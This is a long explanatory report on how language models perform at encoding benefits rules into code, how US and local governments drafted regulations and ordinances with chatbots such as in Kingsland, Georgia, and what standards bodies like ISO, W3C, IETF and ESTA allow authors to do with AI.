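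In the first experiment, the researchers asked language models questions such as whether a foster parent in Pennsylvania qualifies for SNAP. The answers averaged more than 4 out of 5 for being current and specific to the state, but only about 3 for completeness. The models did worst at judging whether a given income was below the state's limit.

In the second experiment, GPT-4o had access to the states' policy manuals, some over 1,000 pages long. Its accuracy averaged between 4.2 and 5 out of 5, depending on the state and programme, but its completeness never averaged more than 3.2. When the team asked who was eligible for SNAP in Georgia, one answer listed being 53 to 59 years old, being pregnant and already receiving SNAP. The model had apparently found a passage about work requirements and presented it as the general rule.

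The third experiment turned policy into structured data. The researchers first let GPT-4o identify the rules, but its output varied too much with the wording of the prompt. They then wrote a template by hand, with fields such as citizenship and the income limit for each family size, and asked the model to fill in the values for SNAP in three states. The model got none of the income or asset limits right without the manuals, but got almost everything right when given passages from them. One exception was how long Georgia approves benefits for. The model gave a wrong answer even though the relevant passage was missing from the document collection. Because people chose the fields, these scores don't show whether a model would choose good ones.

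In the fourth experiment, GPT-4o wrote a program to decide whether a SNAP applicant in Georgia has to register for work. The researchers supplied an extract from the manual that they had checked for completeness, and tried three ways of prompting.

| Prompt | Resulting program |
|---|---|
| A short request | Stopped with an error, because it used a "school status" that it had never asked the applicant for |
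| Eight detailed instructions, such as listing the inputs and writing tests | Ran and was partly correct, but had thresholds written into the code that should have been easy to update |
| Three steps: summarise the policy, write the logic in plain language, translate it into code | Did not run, because it used "head of household" without defining it |

The team had expected the three-step method to work better, but each step lost details. The summary listed people aged 51 to 59 among those who must register but left out the exemption for people who are medically unfit or care for a child under six. The plain-language logic then treated every caretaker as exempt, regardless of whom they cared for. These errors carried over into the final program. The experiment is weak evidence about which prompt is best, because it produced only one program per method and had no test cases from policy experts,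 but it shows how an omission in a summary can end up in code.

### Tests of newer models

No published test from 2026 appears to repeat the Georgia exercise with a newer model, but several cover parts of it. *Right Number, Wrong State?* (Feng, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the Medicaid income limits of every US state and the District of Columbia. The models had to answer from memory, with little or no reasoning. They were right 48% to 68% of the time for pregnant women and infants, but only 21% to 28% for parents.

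GPT consistently gave another state's income limit on 25 of 153 questions, and Claude did on 10. For infants in New Mexico, GPT gave 405% of the federal poverty level, which is New York's limit. A reviewer could easily miss such an error in code because the number looks like a real limit. But an agency would normally give the model its manual, and the Georgetown results suggest that this prevents most of these mistakes.

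In *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, Graus (2026) tested whether GPT-5.1, with reasoning switched off, could recreate the Dutch government software that people use to check whether they need a permit for activities that affect the environment. When the prompt listed the official input and output fields, the model's versions gave the same answer as the official ones in 51% to 53% of test cases on average. One version, covering wind turbine noise, had nearly the same structure as the original but matched only 30% of its answers.

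Without the list of official input fields, GPT-5.1 created an average of 14 to 17 fields, compared with about 10 in the official versions. This changed the information people would have to enter. Graus compared answers only for versions built with the official fields, because the others had no common inputs to test.

Models do much better when the rule is clear and they are given the facts. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), every leading model tested on a UK English-language requirement applied it perfectly, but the small GPT-5-nano scored only 48.8%.

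Real applicants rarely provide all the facts at once. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) tests models' advice about SNAP, not their code, and its best model in October, Claude Opus 5, scored 77%. In the original study in June, models averaged about 55% on both household composition and income questions, compared with 58% overall. Letting them ask follow-up questions raised the average from 28% to 53%, while web search alone raised it to 33%. A chatbot can ask Mia whether she shares expenses with Omar, but a finished program can do so only if its author put that question on the form.

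### Wrong code and fixed interpretations

In a code error, such as the faulty caretaker rule from Georgia, the program fails to do what its author meant. A tester could enter an applicant who cares only for a healthy ten-year-old, see that the program exempts them, and correct the rule.

An interpretation fixed in the data model is much harder to detect. Suppose a language model defines "monthly income" as yearly earnings divided by 12, then writes its own test cases by filling in the fields. One test might be a single person with a monthly income of $2,500, who should be refused. The program would pass this test and a thousand more like it, but none could record that Mia lost her job in June, because the data model has no field for that. To find the problem, a tester would have to start from the statute and a person's circumstances, without looking at the fields.

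Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, comes close to measuring this effect. Four models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5, wrote programs that decide whether a South Korean company counts as a small or medium-sized enterprise, a status that brings tax and financing benefits. Bae compared the programs' results with those of a hand-written program based on one reading of the law, and with what companies stated in their annual reports.

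When Gemini received exactly the provisions it needed, its programs agreed with Bae's program 98.9% of the time. They agreed with the companies only 89.0% of the time, about as often as Bae's program did (89.1%). Gemini had reproduced Bae's reading of the provisions almost exactly, including where that reading differed from what companies did.

Misreadings of the law probably explain only part of the 11% gap. In a sample of 60 disagreements, about a third seemed to involve ownership rules that Bae had left out, and about a quarter a grace period that the company had used before the data began. Some companies may also have misreported their status. But at least one disagreement is about the meaning of a clause from 2014, which has two plausible readings that give different answers in 189 cases. The companies' statements fit Bae's reading in 130 of them and the other reading in 59, and no court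 has decided between the two. Code that follows one reading would fail tests written from the other.

The choice of fields also affected how a model reasoned. Bae's form had a field for whether a company had qualified under the rules before 2015. One program, written without access to the 2014 clause, used that field to apply a different grace period. Its results matched the clause for several years and then diverged, so a tester who checked only the early years would have approved it.

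People disagree over interpretations too. Bae cites an earlier study in which legally trained coders encoded Australia's Copyright Act differently unless they first agreed on its key terms. A language model can write the code without that discussion, so it may choose one meaning of a term without anyone noticing that there was a choice. An agency could have the model list every term that needs interpreting, and have a lawyer decide what each one means before anyone writes the code.

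Comparing a program with records of real decisions, as Bae did, can reveal a misreading of the law that is in both the program and its tests. This works only if the decisions were lawful.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme produced hundreds of thousands of decisions without using a language model. Officials designed the scheme, and conventional software carried it out.

The Department of Human Services wanted to recover welfare overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). Recipients had reported their earnings for each fortnight, but the tax office held yearly figures. The scheme used income averaging, which spread the yearly figure evenly across the fortnights, and compared the result with what people had reported. Someone who worked for half the year and claimed benefits only while unemployed would appear to have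 earned money while on benefits and hidden it. The government then told them to repay a debt they did not owe.

The Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. *Accountability and justice* estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. The *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives a higher figure of more than 500,000 victims.

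Robodebt was already under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, and Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that numerous tribunal decisions had rejected income averaging. The government continued the scheme anyway, but announced in November 2019 that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful the same year, and a class action led to a settlement of A$1.2 billion in 2020, as The New Daily (2023) reported. The government also reduced every debt based on averaging to zero. In 2023 a royal commission, a powerful public inquiry, called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal".

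The comparison with AI-written code is limited because the commission heard that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal. Better test cases would not have stopped people who disregarded warnings. But the mechanism is the same as in Mia's case, and the scheme shows how many people one definition of income can affect. In 2018, a program that averaged income would have looked correct to a tester who compared it with the scheme's own records.

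### Akoma Ntoso and shared encodings

Only one government used Robodebt's calculation, but many organisations could end up using the same interpretation of a law if their software relied on a shared library of encoded laws. Some developers want to build such a library with AI.

Such a library first needs the legal texts in a consistent format. Akoma Ntoso is an XML standard for laws, judgments and parliamentary documents. It labels the parts of a text, so a program can find a particular section and link a line of code to it. The standards body OASIS (2018) approved version 1.0 in August 2018, and its *Public Review Open* (2026) invited comments on the version 2.0 specifications in March 2026. The standard describes a document's structure but does not define words like "household".

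A planning map from the Rules Foundation (2026), a US non-profit, shows statutes stored as Akoma Ntoso and then encoded as rules that other organisations' products can use. One of the foundation's tools encodes statutes with AI and checks the results against PolicyEngine and TAXSIM, two existing calculators of US taxes or benefits.

Different people built those calculators, so they can catch mistakes that a model's own tests would miss. But the calculators can also depart from the law. In a separate US test, Bae found that TAXSIM reduces one tax allowance gradually, whereas the statute reduces it in steps of $2,500 of income. The AI-written programs followed the statute, so their results differed from TAXSIM's by $2 to $52. Adjusting the programs to match TAXSIM would have made them less accurate.

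There is no public evidence that an agency has refused anyone a benefit because of an AI-written encoding of benefits law. Outsiders would struggle to find out if one had, because no US government agency had made its eligibility code open source as of early 2025, according to Digital Government Hub.

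## Regulations and ordinances drafted with chatbots

Some officials use language models to write the law itself. In 2026 it emerged that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft safety rules with Google's Gemini, and that the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia, had produced a series of ordinances (local laws) with ChatGPT. The federal rules would affect far more people, but outsiders know much more about the Kingsland case because the city manager gave a reporter his chat history.

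### The Transportation Department and Gemini

To make a regulation, a US agency normally publishes a notice of proposed rulemaking. The notice contains the regulatory text, which will bind people, and a preamble explaining the agency's reasons. Anyone may comment, and the agency must answer significant comments before issuing a final rule. People harmed by the rule can ask a court to strike it down. Complex rules take months or years.

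In December 2025, more than 100 Transportation Department employees watched a demonstration of how Gemini could speed up the writing of regulations. ProPublica first reported this in January 2026, using department records and interviews with six staff members. The presenter asked the audience for a topic and typed keywords into Gemini, which produced something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking. One employee recalled that the regulatory text seemed to be missing.

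According to one attendee, the presenter claimed that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations, leaving the rest to staff. There is no sign that anyone had measured this, and it is unclear what the percentage refers to. Preambles are usually much longer than the regulatory text, so a model could write 90% of a notice's pages without drafting any of the requirements.

Another employee recalled the presenter saying that most of what goes into preambles is "word salad". But courts look to the preamble for the agency's reasons, and they can strike down a rule if those reasons are inadequate. Even if Gemini writes only the preamble, it supplies the justification that the agency will have to defend.

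At a meeting in January, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said that getting a draft from Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes and that a rule should go from idea to complete draft in 30 days. The draft would then go to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews important rules. According to meeting notes, he said "We want good enough" and "We're flooding the zone."

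The 30-day timeline, which would exclude public comment and White House review, would shorten the time the department's engineers and lawyers have to work out what a rule should require. There are also now fewer of them. The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, who left before the plan existed, compared it to having a high school intern write the rules.

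It is unclear how far the plan had got. A staff member who had attended a briefing on it told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft a still-unpublished Federal Aviation Administration rule. AI could have done anything from polishing a paragraph to writing the whole document. Zerzan also called the department the "point of the spear" and the first agency fully equipped to draft rules with AI. Four senior technology officials in the administration knew of no plan to extend this to other agencies. Two of them doubted the "point of the spear" claim, and one called it "very much a marketing thing".

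Later reports suggest that other agencies were also turning to AI. Ascher (2026) notes in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* that the Treasury has reported a tool that picks out regulations to rescind and drafts regulatory documents. In August, Bloomberg reported that the Transportation Department was using AI agents to sort public comments and detect their sentiment. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has a similar tool that judges whether each commenter supports a proposal, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), which summarises the Bloomberg story.

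These disclosures describe tools rather than specific rules. No public record appears to identify the aviation rule or show whether any Transportation Department rule met the 30-day target. The case shows that a large safety agency intended to draft rules with Gemini and had probably started, but no one can point to Gemini's wording in a published rule.

### Kingsland's ordinances

Kingsland has about 20,000 residents. Lee Spell, its city manager since 2014, often does work that a lawyer, grant writer or press officer would do in a larger city. In autumn 2026 Spell gave the reporter Steven Hsieh an export of 1,974 sessions from a free ChatGPT account, dated November 2023 to September 2026. Hsieh compared the chats with what the city had adopted and published the results in Transformer that November as *Rewrite this as a new ordinance*.

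In the early months Spell mostly used ChatGPT for routine work such as editing emails. By spring 2025 he was using it almost every weekday, according to Guillaud (2026), in *Vers des municipalités pilotées à l’IA ?*, a French summary of the investigation. He had also begun asking it for rules, including some on zoning exceptions, employee benefits and the city manager's own powers. Three examples show how the text moved from chat to law or policy:

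| Text | How ChatGPT produced it | What the city did |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-discrimination policy | From a single prompt | Passed it four days later, changing only the contact details |
| Water backflow ordinance, with fees and a guide (October 2025) | From one request and a series of "yes" replies, in about three minutes | Approved the package two weeks later, almost unchanged |
| Data centre ordinance (December 2025) | By rewriting another county's proposed rules | Approved it 3–0 in March 2026 and later rescinded it |

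On 23 December 2025, Spell gave ChatGPT the data centre rules that DeKalb County, near Atlanta, was considering and asked it to rewrite them for Kingsland. The council approved the resulting ordinance on 9 March. Before the vote, one council member praised the work but said they didn't know who had written it, according to Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026). AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026) reports that nobody had told the council about ChatGPT and that the city has no documented policy on AI.

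News4JAX's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026) describes the ordinance's main provisions. A major data centre had to be 500 feet from residential zoning, or 300 feet in some cases. It had to use closed-loop cooling, which reuses the same water, and document its water use. The ordinance set separate noise limits for day and night and restricted testing of backup generators. It allowed major data centres only on land zoned for light or heavy industry, and only with a special permit.

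Kingsland's code has no heavy industrial district. The ordinance's reference to one may have been copied from DeKalb's text, and a person adapting that text could have made the same mistake. The error would probably have done little harm, since no land in the city has that zoning. Still, software easily catches errors of this kind. DRAGON-AI checks its ontology drafts for nonexistent terms, but nothing similar seems to have checked the ordinance against the city's list of zones.

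The ordinance also let the city manager waive the cooling requirement. This is a defensible policy choice, because a small facility might not need such a system. Reports of the case don't establish whether the waiver came from DeKalb, ChatGPT or Spell. Someone with the chat logs could find out by comparing DeKalb's proposal, ChatGPT's output and the adopted ordinance line by line.

Spell asked ChatGPT for an ordinance on backflow, which is water that runs the wrong way through pipes and can contaminate a clean supply. ChatGPT ended its reply by offering a fully formatted version with definitions and a transition plan, and Spell answered "yes" 40 seconds later. ChatGPT then offered a separate resolution setting fees and inspection schedules, and after that a guide for staff and customers. Spell accepted both.

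*Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* (Downing, 2026) reports that the city's water superintendent did not recognise one of the fees and called another a mistake. The package included a $25 annual registration fee that, according to the superintendent, customers should have paid only once. Over ten years, a customer would owe $250 instead of $25. Billing software would apply the fee every year as written, and the customer would have no reason to suspect that ChatGPT was involved. There is no report of how many people, if any, have paid it.

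This ordinance is a better example of a model making policy than the data centre rules, because Spell did not start from another government's text and asked for a fee resolution only after ChatGPT offered one. From April 2025, more than half of ChatGPT's replies to him ended with a suggested next step, so the model could influence which rules the city made as well as their wording. But Spell did not accept every suggestion, and he may already have planned to set fees when he answered "yes" to the offer of a resolution.

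### The manager's account of human review

Spell told Hsieh that he and his colleagues review every ordinance and that AI is not running the city. He added that the city uses ChatGPT's output as written if it already meets the city's needs. This is reasonable in principle, since changing a few words does not necessarily improve a good draft.

The three-minute sessions, which AI Governance Institute treats as evidence that oversight failed, are weak evidence because they show only how long the drafting took. Spell or a colleague could have read a printout the next morning without the log recording it, and almost eleven weeks passed between the data centre prompt and the vote.

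The mistakes that survived are more convincing evidence. A planner could have found the missing zoning district by checking the city code, and the superintendent recognised that the fee was wrong. If review took place, it either did not involve the people with the relevant knowledge or did not ask them to check these details. When Hsieh asked about certain terms in another resolution the council had adopted, Spell replied that one would have to ask GPT where they came from.

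The drafts also left out necessary details. In March 2025 Spell asked ChatGPT for rules on neighbourhoods of tiny houses. Hsieh showed the draft to a planning official from another county, who found that it set a minimum distance without specifying whether to measure to the nearest house or to the property line. Two officials could therefore read the rule correctly and reach opposite decisions about the same plot.

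Even under the EU AI Act, Kingsland might not have had to label any of this text, because the Act exempts text that people have reviewed.

### How the data centre ordinance fell

The ordinance fell because Kingsland adopted it without a public hearing, which Georgia law requires before zoning decisions. Spell maintains that a hearing may not have been necessary. Eleven days after the vote, the businessman Kirk Tovey asked to rezone nearly 700 acres for an industrial park that could include data centres. Spell learned in April that the hearing had been missed, at a meeting with Emily Floore of the environmental group St. Marys Riverkeeper. Later that day, while working on an email to her, he asked ChatGPT to reword a passage so that it would not sound as if the city had broken the law.

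Tovey withdrew the request amid environmental concerns and an unusual plea from the commander of a nearby naval submarine base, according to The Current's *Camden set to vote on data center moratorium amid Kingsland rezone vote* (2026). In early May the city proposed to suspend the ordinance for 90 days. In the notice, the city manager apologized for an "unintentional procedural oversight", and the city acknowledged that staff still had to work out how the ordinance fitted the zoning rules. The council later rescinded the ordinance.

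ChatGPT did not cause the lack of a hearing, which would have been a legal problem even if the ordinance had contained no errors. But a hearing might have exposed the drafting errors, because developers and neighbours had good reason to read the text closely.

DeKalb County spent about a year discussing the proposal that Kingsland copied. Its commissioners unanimously rejected it on 23 June, as WABE's *DeKalb Commission denies data center regulations* (2026) reports. Kingsland had adopted the unfinished draft as law more than three months earlier. Cities copied from one another long before chatbots existed, but a chatbot can quickly put local names into borrowed rules and produce a document that looks ready for a vote.

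A convincing case of second-order influence needs evidence that a model wrote the text, that an institution adopted it, and that it changed an outcome. Kingsland has the first two, since chat logs show that a model wrote most of the ordinance and the council voted to adopt it. Evidence of a changed outcome is missing. The city does not appear to have approved or refused a data centre under the ordinance, and the timing of Tovey's request does not prove that the ordinance prompted it. The water fee could be such an outcome if the city's billing records show that customers paid it more than once.

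### Why Kingsland left a trail

Kingsland's use of a chatbot can be traced mainly because one official, Spell, cooperated. Hsieh had sent about 150 public records requests to more than 120 local governments, asking for the chats behind their laws and policies. Some refused, many never answered, a few sent screenshots, and only Spell exported a full history. His openness makes Kingsland unusual, so the case cannot show how common such drafting is, and there is no reason to assume that the governments that refused were more careful.

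Journalists in Washington state had some success with the same method. They requested two years of ChatGPT logs from nearly a dozen cities, and Bellingham and Everett responded most fully. OPB's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025) describes most of the logs as mundane, with staff debugging code or softening the tone of emails. Even with the logs, someone still has to find the ordinance that came out of a chat and compare the wording.

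In Kingsland that was fairly easy, because one person wrote the prompt, copied the answer and put it on the council's agenda. A federal rule may pass through engineers, economists, several layers of lawyers and the White House before publication, and each may rewrite it, possibly with a chatbot. The Freedom of Information Act gives the public a right to federal records, but agencies can withhold many internal drafts and deliberations. To trace the unpublished aviation rule, a reporter would first have to identify it.

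### Bridget Dooling's argument

Bridget Dooling, a professor of administrative law at Ohio State University, argues that this lack of information could prevent courts from policing AI drafting at all. Her paper, *Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, is forthcoming in *Theoretical Inquiries in Law*, and Legal Theory Blog posted the abstract in 2026.

The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules, requires agencies to reason their way to a decision. Dooling accepts that AI can legitimately help with this but considers policy decisions "human terrain". If an agency let a model choose a safety limit and then had it write the justification, someone could argue in court that the agency never made a reasoned decision. They would first need to know that a model was involved, but agencies do not acknowledge using AI in specific rulemakings,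 and readers often cannot recognise AI-generated text.

The presumption of regularity makes the problem worse. Under this doctrine, courts assume that officials did their jobs properly unless there is clear evidence otherwise. They usually judge a rule on a file that the agency compiled, and a challenger needs strong grounds to go beyond it. The agency also holds the chat log that might provide those grounds.

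Dooling concedes that the public has never known who writes which parts of a regulation. Agencies don't usually name the staff who worked on a rule or reveal whether an outside interest supplied the wording. In her view, that secrecy was tolerable while people could reasonably assume that agencies controlled the writing. The use of contractors had already weakened that assumption, and she believes AI destroys it.

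That last step seems too strong, because an agency can use a chatbot and still control what it publishes, much as a minister can give a speech that someone else wrote. She is more convincing when she makes the narrower claim that outsiders can no longer tell from a finished rule whether officials decided its contents. The Transportation Department's plan makes that a practical concern.

### Whether the usual checks are enough

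One reply is that the normal procedure tests a rule no matter who drafted it. A pipeline rule might require yearly inspections wherever 50 or more homes stand close to the pipe. Software that schedules inspections from this definition would skip a pipe beside an isolated school, because a school isn't a home. A teacher or safety group can point this out without knowing whether Gemini or an engineer wrote the definition. The agency would have to respond, and if it ignored a serious objection, a court could strike down the rule.

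This reply is persuasive when somebody notices the error. A rule's safety depends on whether it rests on sound reasons and survives informed criticism, not on whether a model or a person drafted it. Challengers can attack the rule's content and reasons without proving anything about AI.

This argument is less persuasive for omissions, because commenters have to think of the school themselves. Commenters also have limited time, so if agencies propose many more rules in an attempt to "flood the zone", fewer people will read each definition closely. The agency may then use AI to sort the comments. The teacher might support inspections and want more of them, and a tool that records only whether the teacher supports the rule could miss that request.

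Ascher, a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, doubts that agencies can easily verify this kind of sorting. To find out whether a model missed an important comment, staff might have to read all the comments again. Ascher suggests testing the tools on past rulemakings, for which the agency already has its own analysis, or checking them against a sample of new comments that staff consider significant. If neither test works, Ascher thinks AI may not be appropriate for the job.

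Judicial review has a similar limit. A court examines the reasons the agency gives, and a language model can produce plausible reasons for almost any decision. People can also invent reasons after the fact, but it takes them longer. If officials chose a rule for one reason and Gemini wrote another into the preamble, the court would review the wrong reason.

Local ordinances may get even less scrutiny. Three council members passed Kingsland's data centre rules without a hearing. Procedural safeguards can justify AI drafting only if officials follow them.

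Another reply is that agencies didn't name the staff or contractors who drafted earlier rules either. An agency's leaders sign a rule and answer for it, so it might seem unfair to demand more information about a chatbot than about a junior lawyer. Ascher also argues that the risks are familiar, since senior officials have always relied on subordinates who make mistakes.

But if an official asks a junior lawyer why a fee is annual, the lawyer can recall why they chose it. A chatbot may give a new explanation that had nothing to do with the original choice, as Spell's remark about asking GPT illustrates. Agencies also kept contractors' names private, but that may be a reason to disclose more about contractors rather than less about AI.

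Ascher uses the comparison with junior staff to argue for stricter conditions than the Transportation Department described. Agencies should generate no more text than their staff can properly check, and senior officials should give the most consequential parts extra review. Agencies should also avoid using models for tasks where checking the output takes as much work as doing the job directly. For example, a lawyer can check that a rule is consistent with one court decision, but would struggle to check a model's analysis of whether the rule is consistent with all of them. Reviewers should also see the prompts, in case someone steered the model towards a preferred answer. Ascher concludes that plans to automate most of the work deserve "extreme skepticism".

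In the Bloomberg story, former federal officials warn that courts may overturn rules associated with AI. One difficulty it mentions is that people generally can't understand how current AI systems reach their conclusions. This matters most when an agency relies on a model's judgement, such as its summary of 10,000 comments. It matters less when officials use a model to draft a paragraph and can defend the content themselves, because courts don't examine a human drafter's thought process either.

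The threat of losing in court could make agencies more careful, but it also gives them a reason to keep quiet about using chatbots. If an agency discloses that it used Gemini, its opponents can use that against it in court, whereas an agency that says nothing benefits from the presumption of regularity. Unless agencies have to disclose their use of AI, as some standards bodies require of their authors, the most open agencies may face the most lawsuits.

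## What standards bodies allow their authors to do with AI

ISO and IEC have published joint guidance on how the people who write their standards may use AI. An advisory group at the web standards body W3C has issued a note on the same subject, and the IETF is discussing a proposal. The entertainment-technology association ESTA has banned AI from its drafting. None of these texts yet requires authors to tell readers of a finished standard that a model wrote part of it.

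### ISO and IEC sort uses by who licensed the tool

IEC is ISO's counterpart for electrical technology, and the two write many standards together. Version 2.0 of their *Guidance on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* applies to every officer and expert who takes part in their technical work. ANSI, the US member of ISO, announced it in June in *ISO and IEC Publish Updated Guidance on the Use of AI* (2026).

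The guidance divides AI tools by who licensed them. Individual tools are ones that experts get for themselves, such as a free chatbot or a personal subscription. The central offices of ISO and IEC, and national members such as ANSI, can also provide tools under a secure enterprise licence. The central offices can do this, for example, within the online platform where committees write standards.

| Use | Individual tool | National member's tool | ISO/IEC tool |
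|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming and research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Drafting emails | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recording, translating and transcribing meetings | No | Yes | Yes |
| Editing, correcting or formatting draft text | No | Maybe | Yes |
| Making or editing figures that show research data | No | Maybe | Yes |
| Translating draft text to aid understanding | No | Maybe | Yes |

"Maybe" means that the answer may depend on trials that the national members are running and on later decisions about governance.

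ISO and IEC allow some AI editing. One rule bars experts from using text or images created by generative AI in any ISO or IEC content, but the same sentence exempts tools that the two organisations or their members provide. An expert may ask a chatbot on the ISO platform to tidy up a clause, but may not paste the clause into a personal ChatGPT account.

Both chatbots might run on the same model and return the same words, so the licence matters mainly for copyright and confidentiality. National members have to check, for example, that a tool keeps sensitive information secure and that its supplier won't train models on what experts type. Experts must also verify what the tool produces, because a licence does not improve the text.

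The table has no row for asking a model to write a new requirement, but it only lists examples, and the exception for approved tools seems broad enough to permit this. However, IEC and ISO also forbid experts to substitute AI for their own participation or decision-making. Suppose an expert asks an approved chatbot what an emergency department's schema should record about pain, and pastes the answer into the draft. A strict committee chair could object that the model had made the decision, and the expert could reply that they read the answer and agreed with it, each with some support from the guidance.

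The guidance lists transparency as a principle but doesn't require authors to mark AI-written text. It encourages them to tell ISO or IEC staff which tools work well and to report possible misuse, so the organisations may learn a good deal about how committees use AI. None of this information has to appear in the published standard, so people who buy it may not learn what part AI played in writing it.

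### W3C's Advisory Board leaves the choice to the author

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) develops standards for web pages and browsers. Its member organisations elect an Advisory Board, which published the note *Use of Large Language Models in Standards Work* (2026) in March. Neither W3C nor its members have endorsed the note, so it represents only the Board's view and is not binding.

The Board sees promise in using models to build quick demonstrations and tests, if someone with deep expertise is involved. A working group can then look at many examples in one meeting and find out sooner whether an idea works. The Board also recommends models for spellchecking and editing, which help members who are not native English speakers, and for checking a standard for gaps the committee may have missed.

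Another recommended use is brainstorming names for new features. This deserves more caution than the note gives it, because developers may rely on a feature's name without reading its definition. A misleading name can therefore change how they use the feature, just as a shortened XBRL label could lead companies to report different numbers.

The Board lists several risks, including copyright infringement, leaks of members' confidential information, the climate impact of running the models, and falsehoods that are hard to spot. It also expects models to be of little help in specifying things that do not exist yet. Its example is a decade-old debate at W3C over what a "view" should cover. Models are often trained only on older material, and much of the recent discussion may have taken place in meetings and emails. This is a fair criticism of a model that relies only on its training data. An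 editor could give the model the minutes and emails, but this would risk a leak if any of them are confidential.

The Board is also reluctant to let AI take the minutes. People at W3C traditionally take them by hand, which makes them think about how participants understood the discussion. The Board fears that a model would attribute remarks to the wrong people and fill the record with irrelevant detail. ISO and IEC, by contrast, let approved tools record and transcribe meetings. Accurate minutes also help trace AI's influence, because they may be the only record of why a group chose one definition over another.

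The Board considers using a model a personal choice and holds each person responsible for what they submit. Readers of a W3C standard can often look up its editing history online and see who changed a line, but the history doesn't show whether a model suggested the change unless that person mentioned it.

### The IETF's dispute over AI-written contributions

The IETF publishes internet standards, such as those for email, in documents called RFCs. Anyone can submit a draft, and working groups discuss them mostly by email.

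On 7 February 2026 Nick Hilliard, a participant, complained to the IETF's general mailing list about "AI slop". Some working groups were receiving badly thought-out messages that looked pasted from a language model. When others pointed out the mistakes, they got oddly polite replies. A model can write such a message in seconds, but experts need time and thought to answer it, and Hilliard feared that they would burn out. Moriarty (2026) recognised the problem from teaching and wrote that AI-written coursework takes much longer to mark when the student hasn't read it first.

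Others defended the technology. Rob Wilton had recently submitted draft guidelines written mostly by AI, and thought they were probably much better than a first attempt without AI would have been. He had reviewed and improved the text, and told the people he asked for comments that AI wrote most of it. Snijders (2026) replied that the AI contributions they had seen so far were "absolute garbage", and that in several working groups AI-written drafts were now getting AI-written reviews.

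Several participants wanted authors to disclose AI use. Brian Carpenter, of the University of Auckland, suggested adding two questions to the draft submission form: whether the authors had used AI and, if so, whether they had personally verified its output. Moriarty proposed testing whether an AI could build working software from the draft. If it could not, the text might be unclear. Orie (2026), who had just written a draft with a lot of help from Claude Code, suggested that documents list the agents and models that produced them, which would tell readers much more than a yes or no answer.

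### Carpenter's proposed guidelines

In April, Carpenter turned the idea into draft guidelines on who counts as the author of an RFC. The rule on AI became weaker as others commented. The 26 May version, *Guidelines for Ethics of RFC Authorship* (2026), required authors to disclose if AI had created a substantial part of the document. By 20 June, in *Guidelines for Assignment of RFC Authorship* (2026), they were only "expected to" do so. The June version also listed AI-generated material among the sources that authors must always acknowledge, but the August version omits this.

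*Principles and Guidelines for Assignment of RFC Authorship* (2026) would require authors to disclose a substantial AI contribution in the acknowledgements. They would not have to disclose purely editorial uses, such as correcting grammar or translating a draft. They could not list an AI as an author, and they would remain entirely responsible for anything it wrote. Carpenter's draft still marks the disclosure rule as an open issue, so the rule may be dropped.

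The guidelines now apply only to the final approved copy of an RFC, so a working group could finish reviewing the drafts before anyone had to disclose the use of AI. Carpenter originally suggested a question on the submission form. With that question, reviewers would have known while they could still act on the answer.

The proposal has no official force. In June Carpenter asked the chairs of the working group on RFC policy to consider adopting it, but in August it was still one person's draft. It will expire in February 2027 unless someone updates it. Even if the group adopts it, some internet standards could be exempt. RFCs come from several streams, and only the stream for documents about the RFC series has committed to the guidelines. The others, including the stream for the IETF's own standards, could make exceptions. Carpenter notes that the engineering association IEEE already requires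 disclosure, but the policy he cites is for its journals.

For now, readers learn about AI's role in writing an RFC only if its authors choose to disclose it. Under the proposal, they might learn that AI created a substantial part of the document but not which part. *Dealing with LLMs in IETF Discussions* (Farrell and Feng, 2026) has a more useful disclosure. It identifies who wrote most of the main sections and states that Feng used an AI agent called Odyssey, while Farrell used no AI. A reader who doubts a paragraph can therefore often tell whether a model might have influenced it.

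### ESTA's ban

ESTA writes standards for equipment such as stage lighting and rigging. In January 2026, its Technical Standards Council approved the strictest policy of the four. The *Policy on the use of Artificial Intelligence (“AI”)* (2026) prohibits participants from using AI to develop the content of a draft standard, form an opinion in a public review, or support a vote. It applies to everyone on a voting committee and to members of the public who comment.

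The ban also covers submitting any part of a draft or published standard to an AI "for any purpose whatsoever". A commenter who asked a chatbot to translate a paragraph of a draft into Spanish would break the rule, even if they wrote the whole comment themselves. ESTA argues that consensus depends on human judgement and interpretation, including human bias, and that relying on AI undermines them.

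ESTA describes compliance as "inherently trust-based", but it does have an enforcement procedure:

1. ESTA may check any text it receives, either by having people read it or by using software.
2. If it suspects AI use, it asks the person for a disclosure and an explanation.
3. It runs detection software on the text to look for "AI fingerprints", meaning patterns that identify text as AI-generated.
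4. If it finds them in a public comment, it irrevocably dismisses the comment. If it finds them in the reasons for a vote, it irrevocably dismisses the vote.
5. The person can appeal.

ESTA's penalties apply to AI-written comments and votes but not to AI-written text in a draft standard, which is the main risk because people will later have to follow that text. ESTA could presumably remove such text, but its policy does not require it to.

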